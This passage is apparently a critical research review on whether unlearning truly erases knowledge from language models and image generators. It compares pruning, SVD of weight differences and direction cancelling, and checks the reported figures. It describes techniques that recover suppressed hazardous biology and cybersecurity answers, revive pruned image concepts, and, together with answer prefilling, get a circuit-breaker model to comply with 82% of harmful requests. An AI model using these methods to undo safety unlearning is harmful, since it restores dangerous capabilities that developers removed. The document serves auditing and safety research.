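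It isn't clear that the pruning came after the unlearning. In Wang and colleagues' example, an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B gave a wrong name for a fictitious author, and a pruned version gave the right one. But they define their task as unlearning an already pruned model, and they explain the result by saying that pruning leaves fewer weights for unlearning to change, which only makes sense if pruning came first. If so, the table shows that pruned models are harder to unlearn, but it doesn't show whether pruning restores knowledge.

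On TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors, the score that Wang and colleagues call "memorization" is high when a model has forgotten well. It is 0.06 for the model trained on all the authors and 0.72 for the retrained reference model. Magnitude pruning raised NPO's score on the 8B model from 0.74 to 0.79, which indicates less retained knowledge, although Wang and colleagues interpret it as a sign of more. The increase probably reflects damage to the model, since utility fell from 0.47 to 0.31.

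The loss of forgetting is clearest with gradient difference. Each cell below gives the forgetting score and then utility for a forget set of 20 authors. SparseGPT is a more careful pruning method designed to preserve each layer's outputs on sample text.

| Model | No pruning | Half deleted by magnitude | Half deleted by SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58, 0.57 | 0.42, 0.56 | 0.54, 0.48 |
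| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.62, 0.55 | 0.83, 0.09 | 0.48, 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36, 0.54 | 0.96, 0.01 | 0.43, 0.46 |

Magnitude pruning reversed about 31% of the forgetting in the 8B model and barely reduced its utility. The same pruning damaged the two smaller models so badly that they "forgot" everything. SparseGPT left the 3B model usable and reversed about 23% of its forgetting, but it reversed none in the 1B model. One row for NPO on the 1B model seems to show magnitude pruning restoring knowledge without damage, but its three numbers are identical to those for SatImp without pruning, so it is probably a copying error.

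*TRACE* (2026) is mainly about another kind of attack, but it includes a small test in which pruning clearly came after unlearning. The researchers used NPO to unlearn texts from MUSE in Llama-2-7B, then pruned the model with Wanda, which Wei and colleagues had also used on Llama 2. Perplexity on the forgotten texts was 16.07 without pruning, 17.50 with 10% of weights deleted, 13.58 with 30% and 5.07 with 50%. Pruning normally makes a model worse at predicting text, so a fall this large suggests that pruning removed much of the suppression.

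It is less clear that memory of the texts returned. Llama-2-7B typically has a perplexity of about 5 to 7 on ordinary English, including text it hasn't memorised, so 5.07 may only mean that the model had stopped assigning these texts unusually low probability. *TRACE* doesn't report the perplexity of a pruned model that never trained on the texts, which would help settle this.

### Two student projects

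Two informal projects from 2026 tested lighter pruning on TOFU and reached opposite conclusions. Both were student projects for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, and each student wrote up the results for the forum LessWrong. The forum's automated moderation rejected the write-up with the stronger result under a rule against text written or edited by a language model. The rejection is not evidence that the measurements are wrong, but nobody seems to have checked them.

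Both write-ups also misdescribe TOFU. The benchmark, built by Maini and colleagues, has 200 authors, and a tenth of it is 20 authors and 400 questions. The rejected write-up gives 450 authors and a forget set of 900 questions, while the other gives 200 questions for the same forget set. These may be errors in the writing rather than the experiments, but they are a reason for caution.

Both projects used *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a collection of shared code and trained models for this kind of research. They also used the same main measure, the average probability a model gives to the correct answer. The project on Llama-3.1-8B reported these values:

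| Method | No pruning | 10% deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted | Recovery share at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.028 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 | 99% |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 | 97% |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 | 27% |

SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't compare the model with its original copy. The model trained on all the authors scored 0.992 and the retrained reference model 0.104. Deleting small weights couldn't supply the details of invented authors, so if these numbers are right, all three methods had left the knowledge almost intact. At 30% pruning, the recovery share was 94% for every method. We would expect this if pruning had removed the suppression entirely and left a slightly damaged copy of the original model. Pruning the original model by the same amount would have tested this, but the project reports no such test.

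Pruning 20% of the weights also raised the utility of the model trained with gradient difference from 0.465 after unlearning to 0.637, close to the reference model's 0.648. A developer who measured only utility would have seen pruning as an improvement.

The project on Llama-3.2-1B found much less recovery. Its best result was for NPO, where pruning 20% of the weights closed 42% of the gap between the unlearned model and the model trained on all the authors. The probability of the right answer rose from 0.209 to about 0.49. For SimNPO and a form of DPO that trains the model to say it doesn't know, no pruning that left the model usable closed more than 3% of the gap. Pruning half or more of the weights destroyed the model's utility for every unlearning method.

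This project also tried SVD truncation, which discards the weakest rank-one parts of each weight matrix. Keeping 95% of the parts or fewer destroyed the model. Keeping 99% halved its utility and moved NPO's score away from recovery by 26% of the gap. That much harm from discarding the weakest 1% is surprising, and a mistake in the procedure would explain it as well as any property of the network. Even a correct truncation would be a weak test, because it removes an unlearning edit only if the edit lies mostly in the weakest directions of the finished matrix, and nothing in the training pushes it there.

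### Why the projects might disagree

The two projects mostly tested different unlearning methods. The 1B project left out gradient difference because the available model had barely forgotten anything. It also left out RMU because the RMU models either failed to forget or became incoherent. On the 8B model, these were the two methods that pruning reversed most easily. Only the 1B project tested NPO.

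SimNPO is the only method both projects tested, and it gives the sharpest contrast between them. At 30% pruning, the recovery share was 94% on the 8B model and apparently no more than 3% on the 1B model. The 1B project tested 20% pruning only on NPO. Model size may be part of the reason for the contrast. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that small models have fewer weights to spare, so pruning may damage the stored facts before it removes enough of the suppression. This would also fit NPO's recovery, which peaked at 20% pruning and then declined.

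Training strength is harder to compare because neither write-up gives the learning rates, and the 8B project trained its own unlearned models while the 1B project downloaded finished ones. In the 1B project, NPO scored 0.209 against 0.116 for the reference model, although according to the write-up all the methods brought the score down to the reference level or below. NPO, the only method that pruning partly reversed, was therefore also the only one that had not fully hidden the knowledge to begin with.

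The measure can't explain the disagreement, but it affects what the 42% means. The probability is an average per token (a word or part of a word), and the model is given the correct earlier tokens when predicting each new one. For a 20-token answer, an average of 0.49 gives the whole answer a probability below one in a million, while 0.979 gives it about 65%. So it is unsurprising that the pruned NPO model reproduced none of the forgotten names, titles or awards when the 1B project let it answer 20 questions freely. At the 8B project's values, free answers should mostly be correct, although its write-up includes none.

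### Does unlearning write into small weights?

To explain the 8B project's result, the student suggested that unlearning may mainly change weights that are already small. Magnitude pruning would then delete the changes and leave the larger weights, which store the knowledge. To test this, the student counted how many of the weights changed most by unlearning were among the smallest 10%. If the changes were unrelated to weight size, 10% of them would be. In one group of feed-forward matrices, the figure for gradient difference was 76%, which is 7.6 times the expected share. Across all types of matrix, this ratio was 2.9 to 7.6 for gradient difference, 4.8 to 6.1 for SimNPO and 1.9 to 2.5 for RMU.

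The ratio means little if "changed most" was relative to a weight's size. A change of 0.00001 is 1% of a weight of 0.001 but only 0.05% of a weight of 0.02, so small weights would top the list even if all weights changed by the same amount. If weights and changes both followed bell curves around zero and were unrelated, about 70% of the weights in the top tenth by relative change would still be among the smallest tenth, a ratio of 7. The write-up defines a change as the new weight minus the old one, which suggests absolute changes, but it calls its average changes "normalized" and doesn't specify by what. The ratios also differ widely between methods, which is evidence against a purely relative measure, because that measure would give all the methods similar ratios if their changes were unrelated to weight size.

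Even if the ratios are sound, they don't predict which methods pruning reversed. 20% pruning recovered 97% of what RMU had suppressed, although RMU's changes were the least concentrated in small weights. The same pruning recovered 27% for SimNPO, whose changes were far more concentrated. The write-up attributes SimNPO's resistance to larger changes, which it says are two to four times the size of gradient difference's, but its own figures show them to be only about twice as large. Size may matter, but concentration in small weights would then be at most part of the explanation.

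Changes might also end up in small weights simply because of rounding. Much training uses bf16, a 16-bit number format in which the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) explains that rounding cancels any update smaller than 1/512 of the weight. A typical training step of 0.00001 therefore moves a weight of 0.002 but never one of 0.02, which would need a step of about 0.00004. Trainers can avoid the problem by keeping a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps add up, but many don't.

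Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how many weights this freezes in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. At a learning rate of 0.000005, 90% to 91% of the weights could not move, so only roughly the smallest tenth could change. At 0.00005, only 36% to 46% were frozen. Saving a model in bf16 has a milder form of the same effect. When Shiromani repeated OLMo-2-1B's DPO training with a higher-precision copy of the weights and then rounded the result to bf16, about 48% of the weights matched their starting values.

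These thresholds could explain why recovery in the 8B project jumps between 10% and 20% pruning. Wang and colleagues unlearned at a learning rate of 0.00001, twice the rate at which a tenth of Qwen's weights could change. At 0.00001, about the smallest fifth should be able to change. If the 8B project trained at a similar rate without a higher-precision copy of the weights, nearly all its unlearning changes would be in the smallest fifth of the weights, and pruning 20% would delete them.

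It might also help explain the weaker results on the 1B model. If the downloaded models were trained with a higher learning rate, or with a high-precision copy of the weights, their changes would extend to larger weights that 20% or 30% pruning does not remove. This is a conjecture, since the write-ups don't give the training precision, and Llama's weights may be distributed differently from Qwen's.

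The small-weight explanation would be easy to test by repeating the unlearning with a precise copy and seeing whether 20% pruning still restores the answers. A more direct test would be to return only the smallest fifth of the unlearned 8B model's weights to their original values, and separately to do the same with only the other four fifths. If the explanation is right, the first change should restore the answers about the fictitious authors and the second should do very little.

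## Reading the unlearning edit from the difference between two models

Pruning an unlearned model requires guessing which weights suppress the knowledge. An auditor who has the weights from before and after unlearning can instead examine their difference, $\Delta W$, and use SVD to find how many rank-one components the suppression depends on. For at least one recent method, one rank-one component of one matrix accounts for almost the entire edit.

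### Why the number of parts matters

Undoing all of $\Delta W$ always gives back the original model, so the auditor subtracts only the $k$ strongest parts,

$$W_k=W_{\text{after}}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top},$$

and looks for the smallest $k$ at which the right answers return. The difference between two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices can have up to 4,096 parts. If removing five of them is enough, the suppression is a compact addition to a mostly intact matrix.

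A small $k$ doesn't prove suppression. In the toy model's erased version, $\Delta W$ has rank one, and subtracting it restores the answer only because the auditor computed $\Delta W$ from the original weights. The subtracted part is less likely to be the source of the knowledge when many facts return at once. A rank-one part can only shift a matrix's output along a single line, by an amount that depends on the input, so it might supply one missing fact but could hardly supply the answers to a thousand different questions.

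### Cancelling a direction instead of subtracting a part

Another way to undo part of an edit is to cancel one direction in a matrix's output. If the matrix $W$ receives the input $a$, its output is $Wa$, and removing whatever lies along a direction $u$ of length 1 gives

$$Wa-u\,(u^{\top}Wa)=(I-uu^{\top})\,W\,a.$$

Cancelling the direction is therefore equivalent to replacing $W$ with $(I-uu^{\top})W$, a rank-one change. ActSVD, the method that removed refusals from Llama 2, uses the same kind of projection but takes its directions from the matrix's outputs instead of from $\Delta W$.

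Now let $W=W_0+\Delta W$, where $W_0$ is the original matrix, and cancel one of the output directions $u_i$ of $\Delta W$:

$$(I-u_iu_i^{\top})\,W=W_0+\Delta W-\sigma_iu_iv_i^{\top}-u_iu_i^{\top}W_0.$$

This removes part $i$ of the edit, as subtraction would, but it also deletes whatever the original matrix wrote along $u_i$. Suppose unlearning added a 5 to the top right corner of a matrix that originally had ones on the diagonal:

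$$\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\text{subtract}}\;\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\text{cancel}}\;\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Cancelling does more damage here, but it is better evidence of whether the unlearned model still holds the knowledge. Like pruning, it only removes things from the matrix, so any answers that return must come from the unlearned model's own weights. It would restore nothing in the erased toy model.

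Cancelling a direction is equivalent to changing a matrix only when the direction is cancelled in that matrix's own output. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, cancelled directions in the whole hidden state after a layer, which also removes what earlier layers added along them. Getting a similar effect from weights alone would require cancelling the direction at every layer, by editing every matrix that writes to the hidden state. The paper's method also cancels a direction only when an input looks unusual, whereas a fixed weight change applies to every input. Subtracting a constant vector amounts to changing a bias rather than a matrix.

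### Harry Potter, hazardous biology and circuit breakers

Zhong and Raghunathan used $\Delta W$ to detect questions about unlearned topics and then to bring back the answers. In each layer, they took the 20 strongest output directions from the two matrices that write the attention and feed-forward outputs to the hidden state. They ran the unlearned model on about 30,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to the forgotten topic and recorded the lowest and highest cosine similarity between each direction and the hidden states. They then flagged any input whose similarity to any direction fell outside the recorded range. The method needs no examples of the forgotten topic, which is useful when an auditor doesn't know what the developer tried to remove.

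They tested three public models: Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on altered facts about Harry Potter, Zephyr unlearned with RMU, and Llama 3 8B with "circuit breakers", a related method that diverts the hidden states when the model deals with harmful content.

| Model | Flagged, unlearned topic | Flagged, ordinary conversations | Flagged, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Zephyr with RMU | 36.2% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
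| Circuit breakers | 95.4% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

The high detection rates show that the strongest parts of $\Delta W$ respond to the forgotten topic, but not that the knowledge survived, because an edit that truly erased the topic could respond just as strongly. To test whether the knowledge survived, Zhong and Raghunathan had to cancel those directions and check the model's answers.

| Zephyr model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
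|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Directions cancelled, strict threshold | 39.7% | 31.4% | 56.5% |
| Directions cancelled, loose threshold | 56.2% | 34.3% | 57.0% |

The paper reports recovering 76.92% of the model's "original WMDP-Bio performance" and 38.61% for cybersecurity. The table shows that these are shares of the lost accuracy, with 25.0 of 32.5 points recovered for biology and 6.1 of 15.8 for cybersecurity. After recovery, the model's accuracy is 88% of the original for biology and 78% for cybersecurity.

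Both results also depend on the loose threshold, which wrongly flagged 8.54% of ordinary conversations. At the strict threshold, with 0.94% false positives, the recovery shares were only 26% and 20%. This is probably because the strict threshold flagged only about a third of the inputs on unlearned topics, so it cancelled nothing for most questions.

The method monitors over a thousand directions, but at most 60 come from matrices that RMU changed, because RMU edited one feed-forward output matrix in each of three layers. In Zhong and Raghunathan's example of a restored biology answer, only three directions triggered the intervention, all from feed-forward matrices in two neighbouring layers.

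*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (Arditi and Chughtai, 2024) had already used only two directions, one for biology and one for cybersecurity. Each was the average difference between the hidden states of the original and the unlearned Zephyr on hazardous prompts in that subject. Cancelling both directions recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Zhong and Raghunathan got similar results without any hazardous prompts, which is good evidence that the two methods found the same mechanism.

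Arditi and Chughtai suspected that the missing 29% in biology was unlearned more deeply. RMU pushes the outputs of certain feed-forward neurons towards noise, and cancelling that noise wouldn't restore anything useful the neurons had contributed before. The pair's preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive. Łucki and colleagues later restored the model's full biology accuracy by cancelling more directions, so most or all of the missing 29% was probably suppressed too.

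In the Harry Potter model, cancelling directions restored only part of the answer. Asked what kind of creature Aragog is, the unlearned model described a character from a made-up "Harry Huggins" story. With directions cancelled, it gave the right series and called Aragog a giant spider-like creature, but it named R.L. Stine as the author and invented a home planet. Zhong and Raghunathan conclude that fine-tuning had changed the model's beliefs more fundamentally than RMU's noise did. That is plausible, because the training taught specific wrong answers and not just a failure to answer. But their evidence is an example, not an accuracy score, and cancelling may also have deleted something that the original model needed. A more direct test would be to subtract more and more parts of $\Delta W$ until the model named the right author, and count how many parts that took.

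Cancelling directions and supplying the opening words of an answer made the circuit-breaker model comply with 82% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The paper compares this with 9.6%, the best result for any attack without cancelling. Supplying the opening words alone had a success rate of 0%. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, so the result measures compliance more than correctness.

### LUNAR: an edit with one part

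Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) designed *LUNAR* to make a model decline politely instead of producing noise. They compute a vector $r$ as the average hidden state on questions the model already declines minus the average on the forget set. They then retrain a single feed-forward output matrix to add $r$ to its output on forget-set text and leave its output on other text unchanged. A version for stronger protection does this in several layers.

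Their formula for the best possible matrix explains why the edit is so simple. Leaving out a small regularisation term, it implies

$$\Delta W=r\,g^{\top},\qquad g=\Big(\sum_{\text{all}}aa^{\top}\Big)^{-1}\sum_{\text{forget}}a,$$

where each $a$ is the matrix's input at one word. The vector $g$ detects forget-set inputs, and $r$ is the shift they all receive. However many facts the forget set contains, the ideal edit has rank one. Ordinary training only approximates this solution, so a real edit will have some weaker parts as well.

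An informal audit from 2026, another student project for BlueDot Impact, found this structure in practice. It tested LUNAR, applied only at layer 22 of Llama-2-7B, on PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts between companies. The unlearned model answered about 5% of the forgotten questions correctly on the first try. $\Delta W$ was nearly rank one, and cancelling its strongest output direction raised this figure to 100%.

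Full recovery is less surprising than it sounds because the edit has practically one part. Removing that part removes practically the whole edit, and subtracting the edit would have restored the original model by arithmetic. The write-up calls the intervention both an "ablation" and a "shift", so it is unclear exactly what the student did to the outputs. Either way, the change acts along a single line and couldn't have supplied the dates and details of individual contracts, which must have survived in the unlearned model.

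The student then tried the harder task of finding the direction without the original weights. At each of the 32 layers, the student compared the average hidden state on forget-set questions that the model refused with the average on other questions that it answered. Layer 22 stood out clearly, and the direction found there had a cosine similarity of 0.988 with the one from $\Delta W$. Cancelling it at half strength brought back 45% of the answers. Higher strengths produced garbage, and lower ones produced fluent but wrong answers. That similarity corresponds to an angle of about 9 degrees, so even cancelling the estimated direction completely would leave about 15% of the shift in place, which may partly explain the incomplete recovery.

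Shen and colleagues had run a similar test and recovered almost nothing. They subtracted $r$ from the outputs of the changed layers and measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.000 for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and 0.160 for Qwen2-7B. They suggest that training never produces exactly the intended shift, so subtracting $r$ doesn't return the hidden states to their original values.

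That explanation may reflect their attack more than LUNAR. If training produces a shift smaller than $r$, subtracting all of $r$ overshoots, whereas cancelling the direction removes only as much as is there. The garbage output that the student saw at high strengths fits this account, as does the Llama score's fall below its value before the attack. The results aren't directly comparable, though, because Shen and colleagues changed three layers in Llama-2-7B and the student changed only one. Repeating the audit on a model with three changed layers would help test this account.

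A model can also recover knowledge without reversing $\Delta W$. The student separately trained the unlearned model with reinforcement learning, rewarding overlap with the correct answers, and first-try accuracy rose from 5% to 60%. Most of the weight changes were in layers before the edited one, and they seem to have steered hidden states around the edit instead of removing it. By contrast, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that in small, fully interpretable networks, fine-tuning on unrelated data consistently moved the weights back along the line they had followed during erasure.

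### Why some edits have few parts

When a matrix is trained, each step changes it by a sum over the words in the batch,

$$-\eta\sum_t\delta_t\,a_t^{\top},$$

where $a_t$ is the input at word $t$, $\delta_t$ is the error signal for the output there, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Every term has rank one. The total has a low rank if there are few distinct inputs or if the error signals all point the same way.

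Zhong and Raghunathan prove that training on a single input, for any number of steps, leaves a change of rank one. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) uses the same kind of limit for small forget sets, since $n$ examples can span at most $n$ directions. A forget set like the WMDP texts contains far too many words for this limit to matter, so the rank depends on the error signals. LUNAR gives every forget-set input the same shift. RMU pushes the hidden states for each topic towards a fixed random vector, and the public Zephyr model has two topics. NPO and gradient difference lower the probability of particular words, and the Harry Potter training taught a different replacement for each fact. The error signals in these last three methods vary much more from one example to the next, so their edits probably have higher rank.

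The evidence for this prediction is mixed. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, also a BlueDot student project, applied Arditi and Chughtai's method to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy before and after cancelling | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% → 53.9% | 57% |
| A variant of RMU | 34.3% → 57.9% | 61% |
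| NPO | 26.6% → 56.4% | 64% |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 34.9% → 42.1% | 19% |

Gradient difference and a variant of NPO showed no confirmed recovery, and cancelling random directions made no significant difference to any model. NPO is the exception to the pattern, but that model wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so its higher score is hard to interpret. Łucki and colleagues' NPO model recovered much less when they cancelled one direction at a single layer.

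Even for RMU, the accuracies overstate the recovery. In a small sample of questions that the RMU model newly got right, only 40% of the written answers gave reasoning that supported the right choice. For questions it had answered correctly all along, 63% did, so some of the incoherence was there before. The project measured directions in hidden states rather than parts of $\Delta W$, so its evidence about rank is indirect.

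Low-rank edits also arise in ordinary fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, fine-tuned two small open models on seven ordinary tasks and found that each $\Delta W$ had a few strong parts and a large bulk that looked like random noise. Random-matrix theory provides a cut-off between the two, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength. Keeping only the parts above the cut-off preserved 97.3% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on their tasks and repaired 80.9% of the damage fine-tuning had done to other abilities.

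A few strong parts seem to account for most of what any fine-tuning teaches, so finding them after unlearning isn't evidence that the unlearning was superficial. The cut-off still gives an auditor a principled way to count the parts that matter. Abro and Tahir's result also suggests why removing the strong parts might not restore everything. The noisy bulk would remain, and it does damage of its own.

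*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found a similar concentration in hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent mostly moved the activations along the few directions in which they already varied most. Further training on part of the forget set often reversed over 90% of the movement along those directions, and much less along the others. The paper derives an approximate formula for the share reversed after $T$ steps,

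$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along direction $k$ and $c$ is a constant. By the time a dominant direction is 90% reversed, one with a hundredth of the variance is only about 2% reversed. The analysis concerns activations and not the parts of $\Delta W$, but the two are related, because each training step adds multiples of the inputs to the matrix.

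Developers can also choose the rank of an edit. *SEMU* (2025) restricts unlearning to the strongest parts of the gradient, so its edits are low-rank. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) also drops the weaker parts. In a test on image classification, its results were fairly stable across different cut-offs but got worse when it kept only a tenth. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) instead gives every direction in the gradient the same weight in each update step. That should spread the edit over many parts of similar strength, so an auditor would have no small group to remove.

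### Auditing without the original weights

Often only the developer has the earlier weights, but a strong enough edit may still be visible in the edited matrix alone. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied ROME, a method that replaces one fact by adding a rank-one change to one matrix. They ran an SVD on the edited matrix and removed the components with the largest singular values. The table shows how often the model then returned to its original answer.

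| Model | 1 part dropped | Best result, up to 15 parts dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 63% |

In GPT2-XL, the strongest part of the matrix closely matched the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama 3 the similarity was only 0.20, so the edit was mixed in with several other parts. Even a version of the test without access to the original weights showed that the old fact usually survived the edit meant to replace it.

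The student project on Llama-3.2-1B worked at the other end of the spectrum, discarding the weakest parts of each matrix. But ROME's edits are unusually strong, and an unlearning run that changes every weight slightly may not show up at either end. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) adds that one part of a matrix may hold information about several facts, so dropping it can remove more than the edit. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their detection method on finished weights instead of $\Delta W$, it was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

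Researchers can also use SVD to look for the surviving knowledge instead of the edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) examined models that had failed to forget a fact completely and linked the failure to particular attention heads that stayed active and to singular vectors of those heads.

Detecting that unlearning took place is much easier. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that recognised unlearned models with over 90% accuracy, even from prompts unrelated to the forgotten topic. In Yi-34B, NPO left a visible shift along the strongest direction of the final layer's activations. RMU's shift was not clear there, but Chen and colleagues found it in the feed-forward output at layer 13. An auditor could use such traces to decide which models and layers to examine, but the traces don't show whether the knowledge is still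 there.

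## Image generators: estimating the weights that unlearning pruned

Some methods make an image generator unlearn a concept by pruning the weights that produce it, which leaves no added component for an auditor to find and delete. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Roots Beneath the Cut*, still revived many pruned concepts by estimating the missing weights from the ones that remained.

### Unlearning by deletion

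A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a written prompt, until a picture remains. In *ConceptPrune*, Chavhan, Li and Hospedales (2024) make such a model unlearn a concept by setting some of its weights to zero. They use Wanda (weight size times input size) to score weights in the feed-forward layers, calling each weight a "neuron". They score them on prompts with the concept, such as a cat in the style of Van Gogh, and on prompts without it, such as a plain cat. They then delete the weights that score among the highest in their row on the concept prompts and lower on the plain ones. The deleted weights make up less than 3% of the pruned matrices and about 0.12% of the whole model.

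Zeroing weights looks like true removal because the result resembles the erased toy model, which no deletion could restore. Fine-tuning seems less final, since *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* found that attacks could reactivate the hidden states of a concept erased this way, and proposed pruning as a remedy. Pruned models also resist hostile prompts fairly well. When Chavhan and colleagues optimised prompts to bring back Van Gogh's style, they succeeded 2% of the time, compared with 32% to 94% for four other erasure methods. The same attack still brought back nudity 65% of the time. The researchers nevertheless describe the removal as "permanent" and suggest that developers could safely distribute pruned models.

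### Signs matter more than sizes

Zhang and colleagues used this method on Stable Diffusion v1.5 to unlearn 12 kinds of object, five artists' styles and nudity, one concept at a time. For each object they generated 500 images and counted how many of them an image classifier recognised.

They first tested whether a deleted weight's sign or its size matters more, by restoring one from the original model and choosing the other at random. The supplement to *Roots Beneath the Cut* gives the average results:

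| What replaces the zeros | Images recognised |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the pruned model) | 9.1% |
| True sizes, random signs | 6.3% |
| True signs, random sizes | 66.5% |
| True signs, large sizes | 85.4% |
| True signs and sizes (the original model) | 93.0% |

A rough calculation shows why signs matter so much. Suppose the deleted weights are normally distributed around zero. Replacement weights with the right signs and random sizes drawn from the same distribution have a correlation of $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, with the originals, so they restore much of the lost signal along with some noise. With the right sizes and random signs, the expected correlation is zero, so the replacements add only noise, which is worse than leaving the weights at zero.

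Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, had seen a related effect in training. A pruned network could still train well from new starting weights as long as they had the same signs as the original ones.

### How the surviving weights imply the missing ones

The true signs come from the original model, which an attacker may not have. But weight matrices are partly redundant. Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (*Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, 2013) noted that a hidden unit in an image network often has similar weights for neighbouring pixels, so a few of its weights predict the others. In the best case, they predicted over 95% of a network's weights without losing accuracy, although they built the prediction into training instead of estimating missing weights afterwards.

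A low-rank fit uses a more general kind of redundancy. In a matrix of rank one, every row is a multiple of the same pattern, so the surviving entries determine a missing one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&4&-2\\1&2&-1\\3&?&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

The missing entry must be 6. A real weight matrix has many such patterns plus a lot of apparent noise, so the fit gives only a rough estimate. The sign is easier to get right than the size. If the estimate is 6 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the true weight is positive about 98% of the time. If the estimate is 0.3, the true weight is positive only 54% of the time.

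Zhang and colleagues found this gradient when they compared their estimates for the golf ball model with the original weights. Overall, about 73% of the signs were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The middle rows of the table are derived from the cumulative figures they report.

| Estimates, ranked by size | Correct signs |
|---|---|
| Largest 20% | 96% |
| Next 30% | about 83% |
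| Next 20% | about 64% |
| Next 20% | about 54% |
| Smallest 10% | 51% |

The sizes were much less accurate. Of the estimates in the largest fifth, 46% belonged there, against 20% by chance.

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) offers an explanation for the gradient. In trained image classifiers, most of a weight matrix is statistically indistinguishable from random numbers, and the learned information seems to be in the few SVD components with the largest singular values. A low-rank fit mainly captures those components, so it should estimate weights well where training made them large and poorly where they are mostly left over from their random starting values.

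Sakai and Ichikawa (2026), in *Sign Lock-In*, report apparently contrary evidence. They found that the weight signs in several trained networks, including the language model TinyLlama, look random and are hard to approximate with a low-rank matrix. Most weights keep the sign they started with. If every weight did, nobody could estimate a missing sign.

The two results are compatible because the pruning method selects weights that are far from typical: they are large and have strong inputs. Even if 3% of a matrix's signs could be predicted with 73% accuracy, the average information per sign would fall by only about 0.005 bits, too little to stand out in statistics for the whole matrix. But Sakai and Ichikawa's result suggests that the same estimate would fail for most ordinary weights.

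### How much came back

To estimate the pruned weights, Zhang and colleagues kept only the more certain signs and took the sizes from surviving weights. The restoration took seven minutes and needed no images or training.

| Model | Erased object recognised | Other objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 93% |
| Pruned | 8% | 80% |
| Pruned, then rounded to 4 bits | 12% | 79% |
| Estimated signs, average sizes | 16% | 84% |
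| Estimated signs, large sizes | 54% | 91% |

(The pruned figure differs from the 9.1% above mainly because the paper gives two different values for candles.)

The recovery share is 54% but varies a lot between objects. Recognition rose from 6% to 71% for parachutes and only from 2% to 26% for French horns. Rounding, which can undo some unlearning in language models, helped little except with French horns.

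The true signs of the pruned weights were enough to revive most objects even with random sizes, but the estimated signs with average sizes brought recognition to only 16%. Wrong signs can also do harm. When Zhang and colleagues kept all the estimated signs for the church model, including the least certain ones, recognition was 11% instead of 62%.

The improvement on other objects, from 80% to 91%, suggests that the estimates restored some of the weights' original function and didn't merely produce images that fool the classifier. It also means that pruning had removed weights needed to generate other objects. Combining random signs with the same large sizes would have been a useful further control.

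For artists' styles, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. After pruning, 82% of images matched their prompts less well than the original model's images did. After restoration, 51% did, about what two equally good models would produce. But the share ranged from 26% for Dalí to 76% for Monet, with only 50 prompts per artist.

Nudity mostly stayed suppressed. On 4,703 prompts, a detector flagged 461 images from the original model and 74 from the pruned one. After restoration it flagged between 50 and 120, depending on how many signs Zhang and colleagues kept, so restoration reversed at most 12% of the drop caused by pruning. On two smaller sets of hostile prompts, it reversed at most 16% and 39%. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as highly effective on nudity, which seems too generous.

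Concepts also differ in how easily they return after other kinds of erasure. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested six erasure methods that don't rely on pruning. They took directions from the original model and added them to the erased model's hidden states. Cats returned in 10% to 81% of images, depending on the method, while most styles and copyrighted characters returned rarely. They acknowledge that the added directions may have supplied the concept instead of uncovering what the erased model still held. The pruning experiment is stronger evidence that erased models retain concepts, because its estimates come entirely from the pruned model.

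### Visible zeros

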